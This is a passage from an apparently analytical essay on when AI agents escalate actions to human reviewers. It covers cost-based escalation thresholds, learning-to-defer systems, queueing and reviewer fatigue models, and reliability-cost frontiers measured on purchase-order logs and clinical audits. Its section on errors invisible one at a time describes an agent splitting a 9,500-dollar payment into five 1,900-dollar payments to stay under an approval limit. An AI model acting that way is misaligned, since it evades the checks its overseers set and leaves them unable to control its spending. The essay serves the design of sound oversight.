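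With a single price per check, each agent can decide whether to escalate without knowing what the others are doing. This works for a batch of independent checks, but not when delays matter. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no ranking computed separately for each agent is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. The paper instead proposes estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and it cost 18% to 31% less than three common rules.

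### Choosing the reviewer as well as the case

Reviewers differ in how well they catch each kind of error, so a company with several has to decide who checks what. Suppose one clerk catches 90% of frauds and 80% of duplicates, and another catches 85% and 40%. A possible fraud and a possible duplicate need checking, missing either error would cost the same, and each clerk has time for only one case. The first clerk should take the possible duplicate and the second the possible fraud, even though the first is better at both. If both cases are errors, the clerks will catch 1.65 of them on average, compared with 1.3 if they swap cases.

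*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that divides cases between automatic decisions and a team of reviewers. One model estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right. Another estimates the same for each reviewer on each case, using past records in which only one reviewer saw each case. Both give more weight to cases in which errors are more harmful. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, within each person's capacity. If it took cases one at a time and ignored capacity, it could send everything to the best reviewer.

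In a test on fraud alerts from synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced losses from wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. In one typical scenario, counting a missed fraud as a loss of 1, the loss per 100 alerts was 3.4 with DeCCaF, 3.6 with a method that assigned alerts one at a time, and 4.0 with random assignment. These gains come from matching cases to analysts. The experiment fixed each analyst's workload in advance, with analysts handling about nine alerts in ten, so it doesn't show how much human review is worthwhile. Real analysts' mistakes may also be harder to predict than those of simulated ones.

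Researchers disagree about whether to train the automatic model together with the part that chooses what to defer. Mozannar and Sontag favour training them together because a model of limited capacity can then use that capacity on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues object that such a model would be worst at the cases it usually defers, and would have to handle them when reviewers were away. This seems to me a strong objection for a company whose review capacity changes from day to day.

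### When the estimates are wrong

The rule depends on a good estimate of *p*. If an agent reports a 0.2% chance of error for the 150 actions whose true chance is 2%, nobody checks them, and the company loses 6 dollars on each, or 900 dollars a day. Shaikh proves a limit on the excess cost that depends on how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, and concludes that better estimates matter more than a more sophisticated rule.

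DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. They inferred each model's confidence from how readily it escalated, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average inferred accuracy was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the inferred figure was 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 too high in another.

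Teaching a model to calculate expected cost is easier than teaching it to estimate the probabilities involved. A small model trained to calculate expected cost from a stated accuracy made almost no mistakes about when to escalate. When no accuracy was stated, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time.

The more harmful an error would be, the lower the probability of error at which review is worthwhile. Such low probabilities are harder to estimate because there are few errors to learn from. Yu and colleagues' risk model had to recognise a 1% chance of error after training on 1,195 days, about 98 of which had errors. It ranked days by risk slightly better than Chow's rule did, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and its total cost was higher (equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416). This test covered one river and used an illustrative set of costs,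 so it is weak evidence against learned risk models in general.

A company that checks only risky actions also never finds out whether the others are as safe as it thinks. It could check 20 of the 800 low-risk actions at random each day, for 40 dollars a day. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, over 22 working days they would find about one error or none if the true error rate was 0.2%, and about seven if it was 2%.

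### Losses that the rule handles badly

For a catastrophe, both *p* and *L* are largely guesswork. Suppose an action could destroy records worth 5 million dollars. If the chance is one in a million, a check is worth 4 dollars and the company should make it, but if the chance is one in ten million, the check is worth only 40 cents and the company should skip it. No company has enough experience of such failures to know which estimate is right. Expected loss also treats a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing 5 million dollars as equal to a certain loss of 500 dollars, although the company might not survive losing 5 million.

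Assigning a very large loss to dangerous actions can make the rule send nearly everything to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 mostly difficult actions by coding agents, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The policy with the lowest total loss was to escalate almost all of them, which in practice would tire the reviewers. Turan chose the factor of 50, and a lower one would have given a different answer. There is also no agreed standard for what counts as dangerous. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe.

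Some errors can't be seen by looking at one action at a time. An agent might split a 9,500-dollar payment into five payments of 1,900 to stay under a 2,000-dollar approval limit. Each payment looks normal, so *d* is close to zero however carefully the clerk reads it. The company would have to apply the rule to the whole batch or plan, using the probability of error, loss and cost of review for the whole. A check can also be worth more than the formula predicts when errors are related. A clerk who finds that the agent has misread one of a supplier's invoices can correct the same mistake in that supplier's other invoices.

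Finally, *L* usually means the loss to whoever pays for the review. Suppose a wrong payment costs the company 100 dollars and a supplier 400. At *d* = 0.8, the company's own threshold is 2.5%, but counting both losses it would be 0.5%. When the chance of error is between those figures, the company saves money by skipping checks that would be worthwhile overall. Making the company liable for the supplier's loss would close the gap. A reviewer may also be biased against some of the people affected. To address this, Madras and colleagues add a penalty for unequal error rates between groups, which can lead the program to defer less often on cases where the reviewer is biased.

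### Hard limits

One way to address these problems is to stop calculating expected loss for the most dangerous actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent escalate if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even a confident agent has to ask before it deletes a file.

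*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the whole system instead. A company chooses the cheapest review policy that reaches a required reliability, and it can also cap the risk of very large losses. If no policy it considers meets these conditions, the evidence doesn't support using the agent in that way. The expected-loss rule, by contrast, always selects a policy as the cheapest, even if that policy is bad.

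Hard limits still use reviewer time. Suppose 60 of the 800 low-risk actions are irreversible, and the company has time for 120 checks. Requiring review of those 60 displaces 60 other checks worth 8 dollars each. If an error loses 500 dollars, the required checks are worth only 80 cents each. The limit is worth having if an irreversible error costs more than 5,000 dollars, which is quite plausible for a payment to a fraudster or a deleted database. By setting the limit, the company implicitly puts a price on the error, as Horvitz pointed out about thresholds set by hand. But it may find it easier to judge whether a loss exceeds 5,000 dollars than to estimate the loss exactly.

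A required review also does little good if the reviewer misses most errors. That is a reason to have the clerk make bank account changes instead of approving the agent's.

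## Models of queues and tired reviewers

A daily budget of checks doesn't account for delays or fatigue. Cases arrive unevenly, so some have to wait even when the team has enough time on average. People who review for hours also tend to get worse at it.

### How long a case waits

Suppose four reviewers share one queue and spend three minutes on each case, so together they can handle 80 cases an hour. If cases arrived exactly one minute apart and every check took exactly three minutes, no case would ever wait. But when ten cases arrive together, six have to wait, even if the reviewers were idle 15 minutes earlier.

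The usual way to estimate the wait is the Erlang C formula, named after Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied how many telephone lines an exchange needs. It assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that most checks are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that no case leaves before a reviewer gets to it. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive in an hour, μ the number one reviewer can handle in an hour, and *c* the number of reviewers. The load, *a* = λ/μ, is the average number of reviewers at work. Then

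chance of waiting = *Q* ÷ (*S* + *Q*),

where

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c* − 1)!

*Q* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*).

The mean wait is the chance of waiting divided by the spare capacity, *c*μ − λ.

At 60 escalations an hour, *a* is 3, *S* is 13 and *Q* is 13.5, so 51% of cases wait. The spare capacity is 20 cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.51/20 of an hour, or about 1.5 minutes. At 75 escalations an hour, 87% of cases wait and the spare capacity is only 5 cases an hour, so 25% more escalations make the mean wait nearly seven times as long, about 10.4 minutes.

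| Escalations an hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Chance of waiting | Mean wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 17% | 0.3 |
| 60 | 75% | 51% | 1.5 |
| 70 | 88% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 75 | 94% | 87% | 10.4 |
| 78 | 98% | 95% | 28.4 |

When more than 80 cases arrive an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 90, it grows by ten cases an hour, and an eight-hour shift ends with 80 cases unreviewed.

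A fifth reviewer would cut the wait at 75 escalations an hour from 10.4 minutes to 1.1. Each reviewer would then be idle a quarter of the time. This idle time keeps the wait short, though it looks wasteful to a manager who judges staffing by how busy people are. Sharing a queue also shortens the wait. If each of the four reviewers had a separate queue, the mean wait at 60 escalations an hour would be 9 minutes instead of 1.5, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog.

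The wait also depends on how much the checks vary in length. In the single-queue model in *Queue & AI*, the mean wait is the product of three factors:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*)/2 × average review time,

where ρ is the share of reviewer time in use and *v* is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean. Suppose one reviewer gets 15 cases an hour and spends exactly three minutes on each. The mean wait is 4.5 minutes. Now suppose a better screen cuts nine checks in ten to one minute, but the tenth takes 16 minutes because the easy cases no longer prepare the reviewer for the hard ones. The average check falls to 2.5 minutes, yet the mean wait rises to 8.8.

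Agents may also send cases in larger bursts than the formula allows for. If an agent finishes a batch and escalates 40 doubtful invoices at once, four reviewers need half an hour to clear them, and the average invoice waits 13.5 minutes even if nothing else arrives.

Each escalation also delays the cases behind it, so the escalation threshold should be higher when reviewers are busy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models tasks that queue for human experts. It assigns each escalation a fixed labour cost and a cost of delay that grows at least in proportion to the length of the queue. With the four reviewers, going from 70 to 75 escalations an hour raises the total waiting time across all cases from 5.2 to 13 hours for each hour of operation. Each of the five additional cases therefore adds about 1.6 hours of waiting, most of it to other cases. If an hour's delay costs 5 dollars a case, each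 additional case adds about 8 dollars in delay, on top of 4 dollars for the reviewer's three minutes. The threshold then rises from 1% to about 3% for a 500-dollar payment and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors.

### When the answer comes too late

Some decisions are useless if they come too late. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a framework for enforcing rules on agents as they run, and uses Erlang C to check whether people can answer escalations in time. Every rule that sends an action to a person must state a reversibility window, the time in which someone can still stop or undo the action without mounting costs. If the expected wait is longer than the window, the escalation is useless, however careful the reviewer is. Besanson connects this to the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and argues that whether a person is really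 "in the loop" can be measured from the queue.

In the paper's worked example, an agent that wants to place an order of 50,000 euros or more must wait up to ten minutes for a procurement manager. With our four reviewers, the mean wait would slightly exceed that limit at 75 escalations an hour.

A test based on the mean wait is too lenient. At 70 cases an hour, the mean is only 4.4 minutes, but about 14% of cases wait more than ten minutes for a reviewer, and about 26% take more than ten minutes to get a decision once review time is included. The true figures would be lower if late cases left the queue, because the remaining cases would wait less. Even so, a company would do better to limit the share of late decisions than the average wait.

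Besanson gives several remedies for a slow queue. The company can add staff, which works quickly in the example because one more reviewer restores most of the spare capacity. It can also reduce escalations by giving the agent a summary of the rules while it plans, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. When the queue is saturated, a planner that halves escalations may help more than additional staff. Besanson also recommends "tightening" the condition for escalation, but by the paper's own account this sends people more cases, which would make the queue worse.

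The company could block the action instead of escalating it. This takes no reviewer time, but it works only if the software recognises the forbidden action. In Besanson's simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, about 27 forbidden orders went through when orders were checked only afterwards, and none did when the software applied exact rules beforehand. When the rules missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, about 3.7 went through. A block also stops large orders that a manager would have approved.

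The last remedy is denial by default, in which the system refuses an action if nobody answers within the window. Allowing unanswered actions would remove the check when reviewers were busiest. But most escalated actions may be fine. If nine in ten are, nine in ten of the actions that the system refuses for lack of an answer are fine too, and the company loses that work because it has too few reviewers.

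Denial also helps only with an action that hasn't happened yet. A proposed payment can usually wait as long as the supplier can, so the window limits how long the decision can be delayed. If the agent has already sent the money and the bank can recall it for an hour, the payment stands if nobody decides within that hour. The equivalent safe default would be to recall the payment automatically.

Besanson's simulation does not test any of this under heavy load, since its two reviewers were busy only about 42% of the time. The argument about overload comes from the formula, so it depends on how closely escalations resemble random arrivals.

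### A backlog that slows the agents

Unanswered questions can also hold back work that isn't waiting for an answer. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated teams of developers and agents week by week over two years. A search program looked for the cheapest team in each of 432 scenarios, counting salaries, language model use and the cost of bugs that reached users.

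In the simulation, agents escalate 1% to 3% of the work items they complete, a rate based on records of real coding sessions. Herbold assumes that a developer needs one to four hours to resolve each escalation. Developers handle escalations only after talking to colleagues, monitoring the agents and reviewing proposed changes to the software's architecture. Escalations they don't reach carry over to the next week.

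Herbold measures this backlog as a fraction of what the team could clear in a week if it did nothing else. Adding similar measures for messy code and unfinished architecture work gives a combined debt *D*, capped at 1. Agents then work at a fraction

δ = 1 − (1 − δ_min) × *D*^1.5

of their normal speed, where δ_min is the fraction that remains at maximum debt (0.77 in the middle scenario). A developer who needs two hours for an escalation could clear 20 in a 40-hour week. If ten are waiting and there is no other debt, *D* is 0.5. Agents work 8% more slowly, introduce 8% more bugs per feature and escalate 8% more often, which adds to the backlog.

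Even at maximum debt, the agents in the middle scenario still work at 77% of their normal speed, so the model probably understates the harm of neglecting the backlog. In the fastest scenarios, 1,000 new features a week lead to about 130 proposed changes to the architecture. Reviewing them at four hours each would take 520 hours, but the ten developers in the largest simulated team work only 400 hours between them. The search still found teams that delivered the features on time, because in this model unreviewed proposals slow the agents without stopping them.

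No team without agents could keep up in those fastest scenarios. In the others, the cheapest team with agents cost less than the cheapest team without them in 72% of comparisons. At the median, the team without agents cost 1.93 times as much. The result depended heavily on how capable the agents were. Teams with the most capable agents were cheaper in 99% of comparisons, and teams with the least capable in 56%. When the least capable agents also cost ten times as much as the most capable ones, teams using them were cheaper in 44% of comparisons.

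Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, so the cheapest teams spent an average of 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs, mostly through agents that reviewed code without human supervision. Developers still cost more than agents in 65% of the cheapest teams. When the agents were capable, developers typically spent 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs and left most new features to the agents.

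Herbold does not report how large the escalation backlogs became, so the results don't show how much unanswered questions mattered. They may have mattered little at ordinary speeds. A team that builds 12 features a week, with agents that escalate 2% of them, gets about one escalation a month from that work. Monitoring takes far more time in the model, at 2.5 hours a week for each agent, so a developer who did nothing else could monitor 16 agents. The 2.5 hours is also an assumption, since there was no data on how long monitoring takes.

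### Reviewers who get worse with load

All of these models assume that a review is as good at the end of a busy day as at the beginning. Waiting times can therefore look good because the reviewers have stopped being careful. If the four reviewers cut their checks from three minutes to two, the mean wait at 75 escalations an hour falls from 10.4 minutes to 26 seconds, even if they now miss half the errors.

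Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let a person's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. Their system, FALCON, extends the methods that learn which cases to defer to a person. Accuracy first rises while the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *m*))),

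where *n* is the number of cases handled so far, *m* is the number at which half the decline has happened, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and eventually falls to about 70%. Every case tires the person equally, short breaks don't help, and a new session starts afresh.

FALCON decides whether a program or a person should classify each case. It learns by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible over the whole session, while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits. During training, a penalty on each deferral rises when the person gets too many cases, much like a shadow price. But a single penalty per check is no longer enough to decide each case separately, because every case the person handles makes them slightly worse at later ones. The best policy may send a difficult image to the person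 in the morning and leave an equally difficult one to the program in the afternoon.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated experts on four collections of images, including everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They scored each method by its average accuracy across different divisions of the work between the program and the expert. On everyday objects FALCON scored 74.0, against 71.0 for the best of four other methods, and on the other collections it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Its lead was larger when the expert tired faster. When each method could train on the expert's pattern of fatigue, FALCON led by 0.8 points with an expert who barely tired, 3.8 with one who tired normally and 5.0 with one who tired quickly. It also led when the expert's fatigue followed a curve based on radiologists whose performance fell over a session of reading mammograms.

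Dividing the work between the program and the expert worked better than leaving it all to either one when the expert tired, but gave no clear benefit when the expert did not. The size of the gains is less certain, because the simulated experts make mistakes at random, as often on easy images as on hard ones. Tired people probably keep getting the easy images right for longer, so a system that sent them only the hard ones might gain less.

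### Escalating less to catch more

Turan applies the same idea to agents that ask for approval. The policy of escalating almost everything, which had the lowest total loss in Turan's cost calculation, assumed a reviewer who never tired. Turan then added approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

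where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to review *C*, then loses two percentage points with each further review until only 20% remains. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the software allowed it without escalating it to a reviewer, or because a tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second. Turan varied the escalation threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

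| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. Sending all 125 lets through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions, which are those Turan judged to need approval or blocking.

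Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data on people. The test was also small, using the same 125 actions as the cost calculation and Turan's own labels for which ones were dangerous. The three reviewers who disagreed about the actions were AI personas, and their majority view matched Turan's labels 74% of the time. The paper shows what follows if reviewers tire in this way, but not how large the effect is.

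The results depend heavily on the assumed slope. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly among the 125, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 52% of them when everything was escalated. If each further review lowered the detection rate by 0.2 percentage points instead of two, the reviewer would miss about 8%, and escalating fewer actions would help much less. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. A less accurate reviewer would miss more at every escalation rate, so Turan treats the absolute figures as lower bounds.

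The order of the reviews also matters. Suppose a dangerous action is the 20th doubtful one of the day. If the software escalates only doubtful actions, the reviewer is still fresh and catches it. If the software escalates everything, harmless actions push the dangerous one back to 60th, and the chance of catching it falls to 30%. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, escalating more would never let more dangerous actions through in this model, because each additional review would come last and still have a 20% chance of catching something.

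That makes fatigue a smaller problem for work that can wait. A clerk with a day's payments to release can sort them by risk and check the riskiest before getting tired. A reviewer who has to answer a coding agent's requests as they arrive can't sort them in advance, so the software has to filter out the harmless ones.

A company could also measure how its own reviewers' detection rate declines instead of assuming a curve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends replaying near misses from past work. The company would first establish the right answers with enough time and resources, then see what reviewers catch at their normal load. Repeating the test early and late in a shift would show how quickly the detection rate falls and how many reviews they can do before it starts to fall.

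## Reliability-cost frontiers measured from recorded work

An organisation that keeps records of past cases can test an escalation rule before using it. It runs an agent on the old cases, identifies those the rule would have sent to a person, and counts how many of all the cases would have ended correctly and how many human checks that would have taken. Each rule gives one point on a graph of reliability against the number of checks. The reliability-cost frontier is made up of the points with the highest reliability for each number of checks.

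Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 old invoices right. A loose rule sends 100 of them to a clerk, who corrects 40, bringing the total to 940. A stricter rule sends those 100 and another 200, of which the clerk corrects only 30, bringing the total to 970. At 2 dollars a check, each additional correct invoice costs 5 dollars for the first 100 checks and about 13 dollars for the next 200.

Replay is most trustworthy when people review only finished work, because the agent would have done the same work under any rule. If a person steps in halfway through a case, the rest of it may go differently, and the records don't show how.

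### Purchase orders, one step at a time

In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a public log of 251,734 purchase-to-pay cases from a multinational company. Each case follows an item on a purchase order through steps such as recording the delivery, recording the invoice and clearing it for payment. The median case has five events, and the longest has 990.

Pal and Bhattacharya's agent is a table of frequencies rather than a language model. They sorted the cases by completion date and used the first 80% to count which activity followed each situation. A situation combines the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice has to match a delivery record, the amount of money involved, and whether a person or a computer system acted. On the remaining 50,347 cases, the agent chose the activity that had most often followed the same situation. A choice counted as correct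 if it matched what the company had done.

The agent hands a step to a person if any one of three conditions holds. One is that the situation is rare, with fewer than 50 past examples. Another is that the past gives no clear answer about what to do next, which they measure by entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of past cases that continued in a particular way and the sum runs over all the continuations. Two equally common continuations give 1 bit of entropy and four give 2 bits. Changes to an order's approval have some of the highest entropy in the log, at 3.19 bits.

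The last condition is high value. Pal and Bhattacharya score each situation from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale of average value and escalate those above 0.6. If the most valuable situation averaged $1 million, the cut-off would be about $4,000.

Their cost equation adds up what the company pays for each case:

cost per case = *c*_A × *T* + (*c*_H − *c*_A) × *K* + λ × *E*.

Here *T* is the average number of steps in a case, *K* the number that go to a person (human touches), and *E* the number that the agent takes alone and gets wrong. A step costs *c*_A if the agent takes it alone and *c*_H if it goes to a person, and λ is the penalty for a wrong step. A stricter rule raises *K* and lowers *E*.

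### The price of one more safe case

Pal and Bhattacharya varied the entropy limit and held the limits on rarity and value fixed. They measured safe completion, the share of cases in which the agent made no uncorrected error. They don't give a cost per touch, so the last column uses an assumed cost of 5 dollars each, the price of a little under four minutes of a reviewer's time at 80 dollars an hour.

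| Entropy limit | Human touches per case | Safe completion | Price of each extra safe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | n/a |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | $41 |
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | $63 |

Tightening the limit from 2.25 to 2.0 bits adds 360 touches per 1,000 cases, which cost 1,800 dollars and make 44 more cases safe, or about 41 dollars per additional safe case. Tightening it again to 1.5 bits costs another 3,800 dollars and makes 60 more cases safe, or about 63 dollars each. A company that values a safe case at 50 dollars should therefore stop at 2.0 bits. If a touch cost 2 dollars instead of 5, the two steps would cost about 16 and 25 dollars per additional safe case, and the company should go on to 1.5 bits.

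*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for robots that can call for human help, divides the total cost of assistance by the number of safe successes. The same calculation here gives an average of 27 dollars per safe case at the strictest limit. This average does not show that the last cases cost 63 dollars each, which is more than they are worth if a safe case is valued at 50 dollars.

Preventing a single wrong step costs much less. Cases in the test averaged about 5.5 decisions, so the agent took roughly 1.4 wrong steps per case at the loosest limit, 1.2 at the middle one and 0.8 at the strictest. Each wrong step avoided therefore costs about 9 dollars when moving from the loosest limit to the middle one, and about 10 dollars when moving from the middle one to the strictest. But a case with several errors is still unsafe if a person prevents only one of them.

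Pal and Bhattacharya also estimated safe completion without checking whether the agent's choices were correct, by multiplying the historical frequencies of the steps it would choose. For single steps, the estimates were off by 3.4 percentage points on average. For whole cases they were too low, at 35.4%, 40.4% and 52.0% from the loosest limit to the strictest. These estimates would give prices of 36 dollars for the first tightening and 33 for the second, so the second would wrongly appear cheaper. Multiplying the frequencies assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, but in the log a case that starts on a routine path tends to stay on it.

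### Autonomous steps and autonomous cases

An agent can take most steps alone and still need a person in most cases. In the full log, 53.3% of steps passed all three conditions at a limit of 1.5 bits, but only 7.1% of cases finished without human intervention. At 2.0 bits, 72.2% of steps passed and 49.6% of cases finished without intervention. A company that used the share of steps to estimate how many cases it could hand over would overestimate the number.

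This happens because a single escalated step brings a person into the case. If every step had an independent 53.3% chance of passing, a case with five decisions would finish without human involvement about 4% of the time. The jump between the two limits comes mostly from a few very common situations, such as having just created an order or recorded a delivery. In the test cases, 33 situations had an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits. They made up only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases included at least one of them.

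A case handled without human involvement isn't necessarily correct. At 2.0 bits, 42.3% of the test cases needed no person, but the agent matched the company's past actions throughout in only 16.1% of all test cases. More than three in five of the cases that needed no person therefore contained at least one mismatch.

### Perfect people and a perfect past

The calculation of safe completion counts every human touch as correct. If each touch is instead right 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and safe cases have the average number of touches, the price of an extra safe case rises from $41 to about $57 for the first tightening and from $63 to about $110 for the second. At 85%, the second tightening slightly reduces safe completion. About 89% of the cases that are safe at the strictest limit were already safe at the middle one, so in many of the added touches a person could spoil a case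 that was going well.

The method also counts whatever the company did as correct. If a clerk recorded an invoice before a delivery and the agent would reverse the order, the method marks the agent wrong even if the order makes no difference. It marks the agent right for repeating a clerk's mistake. Some of the "actions", such as a supplier issuing a debit memo, aren't the agent's to choose, and it could do its job perfectly without predicting them.

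After a mismatch, the replay puts the agent back on the path that the real case took, so one bad step never leads to another, as it can for a real agent. On the other hand, an agent that could read the invoice would have much more information than a table of frequencies provides. The study is better evidence that each gain in safety costs more as review gets stricter than of what either tightening would cost a company with a modern agent.

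### Clinical audits, one case at a time

Chatrath and colleagues avoid the problem of changed paths by reviewing only finished work. Their READY framework chooses the cheapest review policy that reaches a required reliability. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. In one audit, the system must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record and answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepts answers at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician.

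The reliability of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*_h,

where *c* is the share of audits accepted without review (the coverage), *a* is the share of those that are right, and *a*_h is the share of escalated audits that are right after review. No clinicians reviewed the escalated audits in this test. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *a*_h was 90%.

They split the audits at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that minimised

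cost per audit = *k*_m + *k*_h × (1 − *c*),

where *k*_m is the cost of running the system and *k*_h the cost of a review. With both costs fixed, the cheapest threshold is the one that sends the fewest audits to review while still meeting the target. For a target of 76%, they required 81% on the first half, because a threshold that only just succeeds on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones.

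They then fixed the threshold and applied it to the second half. A policy passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Across the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are the two systems compared earlier, which needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to reach 76%. Alone, they were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the first half. In the second half, 221 of Sonnet 5's 264 accepted audits were right. Counting 90% of its 111 escalated audits as right too gives a reliability of 85.6%, with a lower bound of 82.6%. GPT-5.4 reached 82.8%, with a lower bound of 79.7%.

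Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were level on the first half, but on the second half Sonnet 5 was right 75.2% of the time without review and GPT-5.4 69.3%. This difference helps explain why Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable with less review. It doesn't explain why less of its work was reviewed, because the thresholds came from the first half.

The difference in how much review the two systems need matters more than the difference in their prices. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the audits, reports that running one costs an average of $0.92 with Sonnet 5 and $0.73 with GPT-5.4. If a clinician's review cost $30, the total would be about $9.80 per audit with Sonnet 5 and $12.49 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 is cheaper overall whenever a review costs more than about $2.

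As with the purchase orders, each improvement costs more than the last. These are the results for Sonnet 5 on the second half at three reliability targets.

| Audits reviewed | Reliability | Reviews for each additional correct audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.2% | n/a |
| 12.0% | 81.7% | 1.8 |
| 29.6% | 85.6% | 4.6 |
| 41.6% | 88.1% | 4.7 |

Sonnet 5 was right on only 36% of the 45 audits it was least confident about, and on 68% of the next 66. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time therefore improve the first group much more than the second. At $30 a review, each additional correct audit costs about $55 in the first group and $137 in the second.

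### Confidence as a routing signal

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. A risk-coverage curve shows this separation directly by plotting the error rate among accepted cases as the share accepted grows, starting with the most confident cases. If confidence is informative, the error rate is low at first and rises as less confident cases are added. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow's rejection rule to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

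On the first half of the audits, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were each wrong on about 27% of cases. On the half of those cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was wrong 16.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 20.8%. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. If confidence were useless, this would be 50%. Across the 16 systems, this percentage had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a company can't tell from a leaderboard which system will need less review.

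Good calibration means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Good ranking is different, and means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A system that is right on 75% of cases and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to check. One that reports 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one is badly calibrated but would make an ideal router. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) makes this argument and trains a model with the area under the risk-coverage curve as its reward. In a simulated medical task, this was the only training method tested that reached the target accuracy while still answering a reasonable share of cases. The paper warns that coverage could still be very low when few errors are permitted.

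Calibration still matters if a company wants to compare the stated probability with the escalation threshold *c*/(*dL*). READY does not require calibration because it chooses the threshold from recorded results, but it does require enough recorded cases with known correct answers.

Gemini-3.1-Pro's confidence scores carried little information. It used only five different values, which left few possible thresholds. No threshold short of reviewing everything met the 81% requirement on the first half, so its policy sent every audit to a clinician. The policy passed the test with a reliability of 90%, which is the reviewers' assumed success rate.

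That result is also partly due to chance. At a lower target of 71%, the chosen policy for Gemini-3.1-Pro sent 33.6% of audits to review and reached 83.8% on the second half, with a lower bound of 80.8%. The same threshold would have met a target of 76% on the second half, but results from the first half had ruled it out. Chatrath and colleagues couldn't go back and choose it, because picking a threshold after seeing the second half would defeat the purpose of the test.

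GLM-5.2, by contrast, failed because its policy sent too few audits to review, only 10.9%. Its reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound of 72.5% was below it. Even reviewers who were always right would have raised the bound by only about one point, because so few audits reached them. To pass, GLM-5.2 would have needed a larger safety margin on the first half, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%.

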